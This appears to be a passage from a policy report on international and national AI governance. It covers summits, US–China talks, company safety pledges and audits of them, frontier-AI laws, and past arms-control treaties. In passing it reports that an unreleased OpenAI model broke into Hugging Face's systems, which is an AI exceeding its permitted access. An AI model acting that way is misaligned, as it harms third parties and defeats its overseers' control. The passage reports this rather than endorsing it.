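Diplomats wrote this treaty under conditions that would be difficult to reproduce at a summit. An organisation that has produced human rights treaties since 1950 had instructed them to draft one. China and Russia did not take part in the negotiations. The treaty dealt with AI's effect on rights that the European parties were already obliged to protect, so no one had to give up a military or commercial advantage. It shows that governments can write binding rules about AI, but it is poor evidence that they would do so for the dangers named at Bletchley.

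### The UN and the two leading powers

The UN has the opposite membership problem, since nearly every country belongs. In August 2025 the General Assembly created two bodies for civilian AI, neither of which can give negotiators a mandate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence each year without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments and others at meetings the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

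The Assembly created both without a vote. In February 2026, 117 states voted to appoint the panel's members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. That month the United States also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration but not the one in A Coruña, so it did not oppose all international texts on AI. The New Delhi Declaration created nothing, whereas the panel would exist whether or not the United States liked its findings.

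The United States and China have taken a different approach in their own talks. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, during Xi's state visit to Washington, he and President Trump agreed on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for reporting incidents. They also wanted faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026).

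The two governments described the dialogue differently. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote "AI" throughout and "in November 2026". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed replacing it, so the two sides probably mean the same thing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also describes the subject as AI-related risks and benefits. But the dialogue's name would not settle a later disagreement about which incidents to report.

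Before a Trump–Xi meeting in Shenzhen in November, Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the United States and China would share testing methods and set up a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). As of 17 November the talks were still due, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert.

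An alert channel needs less trust than a limit on AI development, because each country wants to hear about a runaway system in the other. But the government that has to send the alert has a reason not to, because it would be admitting that a laboratory had lost control of a model and perhaps revealing a capability its rival didn't know about. It would be most willing to send the alert when the danger was about to cross the border anyway.

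*The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security institute GCSP, argues more hopefully that both countries are moving towards testing the most capable models for dangerous abilities before release. Its American example is the voluntary scheme that Trump ordered in June 2026, and its Chinese example is a framework from the Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia, a safety organisation. The people who do the testing do have common ground, but a laboratory's framework does not commit Beijing to anything, and it is unclear whether the two governments would let each other see the results.

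### What the summits left behind

Defenders of the summits can point to diplomatic and practical results. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the progress at Bletchley "nothing less than a major diplomatic achievement", given the risks and given that Britain had persuaded China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign alongside the United States and the EU. In a statement to the UK Parliament, the British government said it had also launched the first AI safety institute, a public body that tests AI models. It added that leading companies had published safety policies after Britain encouraged them to, and that Yoshua Bengio would lead an international report on the state of the science.

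The International AI Safety Report is the summits' clearest achievement, since it probably would not exist without them. Over 100 people contributed to the first full edition, published shortly before the Paris meeting. It gives officials from different countries a common account of what AI systems can do and how they might fail. The summits also gave diplomats common terms. The Seoul ministers could describe severe risks in some detail partly because diplomats had already spent six months discussing "frontier AI" and loss of human control.

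The summit declarations played a limited part in creating the national AI safety institutes. Britain set up the task force that became its institute months before the Bletchley summit, and any government can fund a testing laboratory without the agreement of others. The summits did encourage other countries to set up institutes, and gave the institutes a way to work together. But that cooperation depends on national politics. Days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

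By the Paris summit, many early supporters had become critics. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign a statement it considered vague and unambitious, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity". CSIS found that scientists and campaigners were now discussing safety and loss of control at side events, while leaders announced investments on the main stage. Some European officials told CSIS they were considering asking for the summits to end.

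The critics are right that the summits produced no rules for governments, and the failure over thresholds makes it difficult to argue that governments were quietly using them to prepare some. But even if a summit is a poor place to make law, it can be a good place to build the capacity that law would need. Inspectors have to know how to test a model before a treaty can send them to a laboratory. The defenders' case therefore depends on whether governments eventually use that capacity to support firmer commitments, and Britain has now given them an opportunity to do so.

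### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The AI Security Institute had told him that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nothing reliably proves they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Britain created the institute around the time of the first summit, so the institute's role in prompting the proposal supports those who defend the summits.

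Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails":

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
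- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third go further than most of the summit texts, because an outsider could check whether a country had put them into practice. The first and last are hopes about how AI will turn out that nobody knows how to guarantee. The announcement does not mention a treaty or legal duties. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026.

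Britain is also putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting protects British companies from rules their competitors don't face. But passing a law first, despite that disadvantage, would have signalled that Britain meant what it proposed. Other governments may copy its decision to wait.

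The compact also brings back the veto that the AI summits had avoided, because the G20 normally works by consensus. That rule is somewhat flexible, since in 2025 the other members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg while the United States boycotted the meeting. But a compact on frontier AI without the United States would leave out most of the companies it was meant to cover. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs both the United States and China on board.

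The United States holds the G20 presidency until Britain takes over. In September, a White House official said the country would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies, according to *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026). *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) reports that the administration was divided over AI strategy. Later that month, the administration agreed to the dialogue with China. Britain could accommodate the American position by leaving the checks to national institutes, but each government would then judge its own companies.

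Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that a crisis could produce lasting international rules if officials are prepared for it, and recommends drafting "off-the-shelf" treaties and agreeing red lines in advance. To agree red lines, governments would first have to define which risks are unacceptable, a task their ministers took on in Seoul.

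## Audits of company pledges, and the pledges that became law

At the Seoul summit, ministers planned to work on common risk thresholds, and AI companies promised to write their own. Most of the companies did, so they have a better record on thresholds than governments. But each company chose its own thresholds, and several have since weakened their most important promise, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe enough. The European Union and three American states have turned some of the less demanding promises into law.

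### What companies promised

Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Nine were American, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Among the others were Mistral from France, Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, from China. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company undertook to:

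- assess the risks of its most capable models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training
- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them
- explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds
- refrain from developing or deploying a model at all if it could not do so
- publish a safety framework showing how it had met these commitments by the summit in France, which took place in February 2025.

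The promise to stop got the most attention. Yoshua Bengio singled it out for praise, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*.

Each company judges its own compliance. It goes ahead with a risky model only if it assesses that the remaining risk is below a threshold it set itself. Governments can advise on the thresholds and receive confidential information "as appropriate", but nobody outside the company is responsible for deciding whether it has met its commitments. Companies only have to explain "how, if at all," outsiders are involved in checking.

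Companies can also change their approach if they publish their reasons. A company whose model crossed a threshold could therefore raise the threshold, explain why and still comply with the commitments.

### Who kept the promise to publish

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed company safety frameworks in 2023 and tracks them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in December 2025, the same number METR (2025) had reported in March, so no further company had published one in nine months. By December, four more companies had signed the Seoul commitments, bringing the total to 20 signatories.

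METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu (now Z.ai). IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral and Z.ai still had no published framework in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

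Publishing a framework is only part of the promise. Of the 12 frameworks that METR examined, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six companies appear on all three of METR's lists: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. So at the end of 2025, 60 per cent of signatories had published a framework, but only 30 per cent had one that covered the central promises.

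The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, had reached a similar verdict shortly after the deadline. It graded the original 16 signatories and found that ten had publicly failed to fulfil at least one part of the commitments. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. Even the better frameworks had vague thresholds that did not cover every serious risk.

In the Future of Life Institute's broader index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The experts complained that frameworks often lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear statement of who could halt a release.

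The institute is not a neutral examiner, because one of its indicators is whether a company endorsed the institute's own call for a ban on superintelligence. But its complaints about frameworks match those of the Midas Project. METR's count is the most objective of the three because it mainly records whether a clause exists, but this also means it doesn't measure how good the clause is.

### Scoring the White House pledges

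The most detailed audit covers an earlier set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. These included having people probe their models for dangerous behaviour, protecting the models from theft and reporting their limitations. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues checked what all 16 had disclosed by the end of 2024.

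They worked in four steps:

1. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company limits which employees can access its model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it.
2. They searched each company's publications for evidence.
3. Two researchers independently gave the company 1 point for each indicator it satisfied and 0 if they found too little evidence.
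4. All four researchers discussed the cases in which the two scorers disagreed.

The average score was about 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13. The initial signatories of July 2023 averaged 69 per cent, and those that joined in September averaged 45. The two groups may have differed before they signed, so the gap does not mean that signing earlier made a company behave better.

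Scores also varied a great deal between promises:

| Promise | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that made no such models got full marks automatically. The eight that did averaged 84%. |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero. |
| Protecting model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero, some of which largely did not develop models. |
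| Sharing information with government (one indicator) | 12.5% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic qualified, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. |

### What public disclosures leave out

A low score can mean that a company did nothing or that it did not disclose what it did. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised the White House that they would publish evidence of compliance. They also have good reason not to publish their security measures, because a detailed account would help someone steal the model weights. A score of 17 per cent for weight security is therefore weak evidence that security was poor, though some companies disclosed more, which suggests that the others could have too.

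High scores can also be misleading, because Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company also did things that worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

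Vague promises make this sort of leniency hard to avoid. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of 480 scores, partly because the commitments were loosely worded. It is unclear, for example, what a company would have to do to fail to "advance" privacy. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a review a year after the first pledges, found that Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment to reward people who report flaws. But their programmes excluded important problems, such as tricks that get a model to ignore its safety training.

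Public documents are also a poor guide to how carefully a company did something. A whistleblower told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into one week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. A scorer who checked only whether OpenAI had tested the model would have given it the point. OpenAI's progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025), lists security grants and operations against misuse, which shows that the company was active but not that its tests were adequate.

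Companies sometimes disclose their own failures. In a 2024 review still on its website, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had completed a set of safety evaluations three days after its own three-month limit. Its new policy extended the limit to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". The lapse was small and the reason plausible, but a regulated company could not have doubled its own deadline.

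Even a perfect audit would not show whether the pledges changed companies' behaviour. Every company reported its models' capabilities, for example, but each had a commercial reason to do so anyway. To measure the pledges' effect, a researcher would have to estimate what each company would have done without signing, and no one has found a good way to do that.

### Promises that companies rewrote

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the original policy's central commitment as a promise to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise with one that depends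 on competitors. OpenAI had added a clause about competitors to its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025.

| Company | Promise | Revision or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind (2023, quoted by PC Gamer) | It will delay if it is ahead and cannot show that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" (2026) |
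| OpenAI | "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has sufficiently minimised the risks (OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*) | If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements" (OpenAI, 2025) |

Anthropic cited a "collective action problem" to justify changing a promise it had already made. If one company paused while the rest went ahead, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described the same prisoner's dilemma again in September.

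The new policy requires Anthropic to delay if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model can show that its risks are contained. In the second case, Anthropic will wait until it matches them. The policy doesn't require it to wait if it is level with a careless rival. That position is one of the most dangerous in the models of AI races, and probably the one where a promise to pause would have mattered most.

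Anthropic noted that this situation had not yet arisen when it made the change. It also added duties to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, get outside reviews of some of those reports and commission a check of its own compliance about once a year. In April it clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought appropriate. But a company has that freedom without a policy, and the old promise was valuable because it limited that freedom.

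OpenAI set four conditions on its clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was adjusting its requirements, judge that doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than its rival's. These are sensible limits, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the policy "isn't much of a commitment" anyway, because it doesn't specify how confident the company must be that its safeguards work.

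A conditional promise can be better than an unconditional one that nobody believes, and a threat to respond to cheating can help sustain cooperation. But OpenAI's clause can apply even if nobody has cheated. A release by a company that never signed anything, such as DeepSeek, would be enough to trigger it, and DeepSeek might welcome that. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors is closer to the stag hunt, since it promises restraint if everyone else shows it. But it requires "strong evidence" about all its rivals, which Anthropic would struggle to get without some means of verification.

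The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One of its reviewers described a "moving goalpost". Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider such promises by AI companies worthless.

In Anthropic's defence, the Seoul commitments allow companies to revise their approach if they explain why, and Anthropic explained its changes at length. But the companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they can't keep below their thresholds, with no exception for a company with reckless competitors. A policy that lets Anthropic go ahead with such a model because its rivals are doing so is hard to reconcile with that promise.

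### Pauses with and without a promise

OpenAI's threshold did seem to constrain it in one case. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra, a model in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which its framework requires safeguards even during development. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused one type of training for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also kept many tasks involving Astra on hold until they met a stricter security standard. OpenAI wrote that the security work had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

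It is hard to know how much of this was due to the framework. Another unreleased OpenAI model had just broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and any company might have paused after that. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company has since confirmed that Astra is at the Critical level and prepared to release it with stronger safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also rewriting the framework now that its models are reaching the thresholds. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, as OpenAI says it will, or remove an obstacle to releasing the models.

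Anthropic, which had dropped its unconditional promise, also delayed a model. On 30 November 2026 it postponed its next release by six weeks to work on protections, and Amodei said the delay could be longer if he was not satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Investors evidently did not expect the delay to do much damage, so it is a weaker signal of concern than the lost sales alone would suggest.

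One company paused when its written policy called for safeguards, and the other paused when its policy probably let it choose whether to. Both pauses were short, and management decided when to end them.

### From pledge to statute

Four sets of rules now cover some of the same ground as the pledges:

- The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives details. Companies don't have to sign the code, but following it is the simplest way to show that they comply with the act.
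- California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (2026) summarises it in *New York RAISE Act*.
- Illinois's SB 315, a similar law, takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The central provision of California's law closely resembles the Seoul promise. METR reports that a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that covers thresholds for catastrophic risk. The main change is the duty to comply, since a company that ignores its own framework is now breaking the law.

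| Duty | Seoul commitments | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | By February 2025. Companies may revise it if they give reasons. | California and New York require it of large developers. The EU code requires signatories to give one to the regulator, but they publish at most a summary. |
| Report serious incidents | No deadline, only a promise to work towards sharing information | Within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The EU code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. |
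| Let outsiders check | Explain "how, if at all," they are involved | Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so. The EU code calls for outside evaluators in many cases. |
| Pay for a breach | Nothing | Up to $1 million per violation in California and for a first violation in New York. In the EU, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. |
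| Stop if the risk is too high | "Not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" | No general duty in California or New York. Signatories of the EU code may proceed only if they judge the risks acceptable, and the European Commission can have a model withdrawn from the market. |

The laws are stricter than the pledges on most duties. Companies that delayed their frameworks for 16 months, as Mistral and Z.ai did, would break California's law if it applied to them. The EU code also requires signatories to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. This addresses a common criticism of the voluntary frameworks, though the companies still choose the levels.

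The European fines can be much larger than the American ones. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of any covered developer's annual revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the European maximum would be $300 million. The American fines are too small to deter a large company that expects to gain a lot from a breach, so the American laws probably depend more on publicity and the company's wish to avoid a court case.

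Binding rules can also be revoked or delayed. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was mandatory, but President Trump rescinded it, while nobody revoked the White House pledges. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as in hiring, until December 2027 or later. That change needed a public legislative process, whereas Anthropic could rewrite its pause commitment with its own board's approval.

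### The missing duty to stop

Legislators have tried to write a duty to stop into law. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. New York's legislature included a similar prohibition in the first version of the RAISE Act, which it passed in 2025, but the changes Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated before signing removed it.

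SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework, which should make a promise to pause enforceable if the framework includes one. But the company can amend the framework to remove that promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons.

This also gives companies a reason to promise less, because an ambitious pledge that brings good publicity and little risk under a voluntary system could lead to a fine under SB 53. Companies can avoid this problem by writing one document to comply with the law and keeping their boldest promises in another that is harder to enforce. Under its policy, Anthropic addresses SB 53's requirements in "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to cover California's law and the EU code. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) distinguishes this framework from its Preparedness Framework, which includes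 practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

SB 53 may not have caused Anthropic to drop its unconditional pledge to pause, even though the change came less than two months after the law took effect. Anthropic gave competition as the reason, and OpenAI had added its clause about rivals five months before California passed the law. The separate documents may also have an innocent explanation, since each law uses its own definitions.

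The American government already has some power to stop a model, a step the companies promised in Seoul and the state laws omit. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, the Future of Life Institute reports. But the department acted at its discretion, without a published threshold that would let developers know in advance when they had to stop.

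### Why legislatures could do what diplomats could not

A legislature does not need the consent of everyone it binds. If OpenAI opposes a bill in California, the majority can pass it anyway, and the company must obey or stop doing business there. A majority of states negotiating in Geneva could not bind Russia without its consent. A state also has prosecutors and courts to deal with a company that breaks the rules.

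Law also partly solves the problem Anthropic complained of, because when every large developer in a market has to report incidents, none loses customers to a rival by reporting them. A company that already has a safety framework may even want the law, since it has done most of the work needed to comply and its competitors haven't. This helps explain why publication and reporting became law first. Most leading American developers had frameworks before California required one, so the law changed little for them.

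The EU falls between a national government and a treaty organisation. Its AI Act sets common, binding rules on frontier AI for 27 member countries, which makes the Act the clearest exception to the general pattern of weak international agreements. The members did not have to negotiate a new treaty because earlier treaties had given common institutions the power to pass laws, usually without letting one government veto them. Abbott and colleagues call this delegation, and no global body has similar powers over AI.

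Domestic laws can have effects abroad. The EU's rules apply to any company that offers its models there, and OpenAI wrote a single document for the EU and California that uses "systemic" risks to mean both the catastrophic risks in California's law and the systemic risks in the EU's. A company that has to satisfy several regulators has an incentive to make their rules converge. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (2026) calls for a mechanism to align national and international standards. Convergence could produce fairly uniform rules, without a treaty, for companies that sell worldwide. But those rules would not cover a Chinese laboratory that sold only at home, or a government that built models for its own armed forces.

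The comparison between domestic and international law is limited, because the duty that would burden companies most did not become law in California or New York either, even though both states had a legislature, courts and a majority in favour. A governor who worries that AI companies will leave the state, or that the United States will fall behind China, faces a smaller version of the problem governments face when they negotiate with one another. Legislatures found it easy to require measures that companies could take without becoming less competitive, and diplomats would probably find those measures easiest to agree on too.

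### Did the pledges help or delay the laws?

The strongest evidence that the pledges helped is that, according to GovAI, company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the AI Act. California legislators could copy an existing practice instead of inventing one, and companies could hardly claim that publishing a framework was impossible. In 2024, several people similarly told Transformer that voluntary commitments were quick to set up and let policymakers see prototypes of rules in action.

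GovAI's claim fits the American laws and the EU code better than the AI Act as a whole. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, more than two years before Anthropic published the first framework, so the pledges can't be why Europe decided to legislate. They may have influenced the details of its requirements for the most capable models.

Laws have also influenced company pledges. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. No additional company published a framework in the nine months of 2025 between METR's two counts, after the Seoul deadline and before most of the laws took effect.

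Some argue that pledges cause delay because they make a problem look as though someone is dealing with it. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can "give the illusion" that a company has taken significant action when it has changed nothing. The companies told the White House that they intended to keep their commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. More than three years later, Amodei was still offering only "an early outline" of possible legislation on frontier AI, and six companies had just signed another voluntary accord with a different president.

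The pledges may have delayed a federal law, but Congress might not have passed one anyway. It has struggled to legislate on other technologies, such as social media, where companies made no comparable pledges to the White House. The pledges did not stop California from passing SB 53 sixteen months after the Seoul summit, though they may have shaped what states considered reasonable to require. When SB 53 passed, most large developers were publishing safety frameworks, but none had yet stopped work on a model because its framework required it.

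## Earlier treaties that grew out of shared alarm

California and New York found it easiest to impose requirements that put companies at little disadvantage against their competitors. The treaties that rival governments have made about weapons and pollution over the decades give a rough idea of whether this is also true between countries. Several of those treaties took less time than the thirteen years governments have already spent discussing autonomous weapons.

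| Treaty | First alarm | Text agreed | Years | Who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | 1954: fallout from an American test sickens a Japanese fishing crew | 1963 | 9 | American generals and weapons scientists. France and China never joined. |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1968: Britain proposes a separate treaty | 1971 | 3 | The Soviet Union, until 1971 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1974: two chemists warn that CFCs could destroy ozone | 1987 | 13 | Chemical companies, Britain and France |
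| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1915: first large gas attack of the First World War | 1992 | 77 | At different times, both superpowers |
| CCW protocol on blinding lasers | 1986: Sweden and Switzerland propose a ban | 1995 | 9 | The United States, until 1995 |
| Landmine convention | 1992: campaigners form an international coalition | 1997 | 5 | The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan |
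| Kyoto Protocol | 1988: a NASA scientist tells Congress that warming has begun | 1997 | 9 | The US Senate and oil exporters |
| Cluster munition convention | 1974: Sweden and others propose a ban | 2008 | 34 | The United States, Russia, China and Israel |

The starting dates are partly arbitrary. States banned the use of both gas and germs in war in 1925, and counting from then would make the biological treaty's gap 46 years instead of three. Counting from 1980, when negotiators in Geneva set up a working group on chemical weapons, would cut the chemical treaty's gap to 12 years.

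### One conference, two weapons

By the early 1990s several armies were developing portable lasers that could burn a soldier's retinas from far away. The Red Cross brought together doctors, lawyers and weapons specialists, who warned that the blindness would be permanent and untreatable. In 1995 a Chinese company was advertising one of these weapons, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted model. The Pentagon opposed a ban until that September, when it adopted a policy against lasers designed to blind people permanently. Six weeks later, in Vienna, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed by consensus to ban them.

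The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons prohibits using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It does not prohibit making them, provides for no inspections and does not cover blindness that other lasers cause incidentally. Armies could therefore keep the lasers they relied on to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors. Nobody has documented widespread use of blinding lasers since, but it is hard to know how much of this is due to the protocol, because a soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead.

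The same delegates also negotiated on landmines during those three weeks but reached no agreement. When they reconvened, in May 1996, they adopted rules that required anti-personnel mines to be detectable, and to destroy themselves if armies laid them outside marked and guarded areas. States could postpone some of these duties for nine years. The consensus rule applied to both weapons, so it alone cannot explain why only blinding lasers were banned. Armies had stockpiled millions of mines and had plans that depended on them, while almost none had a blinding laser.

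Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites a *Guardian* report that the CCW had passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years. Paul Hannon, a veteran of the landmine campaign, also criticized the CCW in a comment under Løvold's article, saying it had "achieved nothing of substance since 1995".

Yet in 2003 the parties adopted a protocol on explosive remnants of war, meaning shells and bombs that failed to explode or that armies left behind. Once fighting ends, whoever controls the ground must mark and clear them, and the forces that fired them must help, for example by sharing records of where they did so. The protocol is binding, but it bans no weapon, and many of its duties apply only where feasible. The *Guardian*'s statement is therefore correct if "regulating weapons" means limiting which weapons armies may use or how they may use them. The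 parties last banned a weapon in 1995, last set limits on use in May 1996 and last adopted a new protocol in 2003. Even the 2003 protocol fits the pattern in Vienna, because an army's heaviest duties under it apply after the war is over.

### Negotiating somewhere else

In the 1990s, landmines killed or maimed thousands of people a year, often farmers and children in countries whose wars had ended. In October 1996, five months after the CCW's compromise, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments to return in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. Austria wrote the first draft, and diplomats finished the text in Oslo in less than three weeks.

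The organisers asked states that wanted to participate fully in the talks to endorse the aim of a ban beforehand, and two-thirds of those states could adopt the text. In Oslo, the United States asked for an exception for Korea and a long transition period. Under a consensus rule, it could have held up the treaty until it got both. But it lacked the votes, so it withdrew its proposals and did not join the treaty.

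In December 1997, 122 governments signed the convention banning anti-personnel mines. Its members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013. The end of several wars and funding for mine clearance also helped, and casualties have risen again since 2013.

The treaty's effect on countries that did not join is harder to judge. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, and campaigners attribute this partly to the stigma the treaty created. But American exports stopped in 1992, before the treaty existed, and in 2024 President Biden sent mines to Ukraine. Even some members decided to leave. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced their withdrawal in 2025, which required only six months' notice because none of them was at war.

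Cluster munitions scatter dozens or hundreds of small bombs, and those that fail to explode act much like mines. In 2006 Israel left hundreds of thousands of unexploded bomblets in southern Lebanon, most of them from attacks in the last three days of its war with Hezbollah. That November the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons declined to negotiate a ban, and Norway immediately announced talks of its own. Forty-six governments endorsed the goal of a ban in Oslo the following February, and 107 adopted a treaty in Dublin fifteen months later.

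Britain had used cluster munitions in Iraq in 2003 and wanted to keep some types, but it conceded in the last days of the Dublin conference. The negotiators made joining easier by letting members fight alongside countries that still used the weapons. They also exempted munitions with fewer than ten large bomblets that can each find and hit a single target. Some of these are autonomous weapons by the Red Cross's definition, because they search the ground below for a vehicle and attack it on their own.

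Members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions have destroyed all the stocks they declared, which held about 179 million bomblets. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and Lithuania left the convention in 2025.

The new treaty also changed the bargaining inside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China supported a weaker protocol there, which would have prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980. In November 2011 about 50 states blocked it, mainly because they already had a stricter treaty and feared that a weaker one would legitimise newer cluster munitions. In November 2026, by contrast, supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons accepted a weak mandate because they feared leaving with nothing, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*).

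### Treaties between rivals

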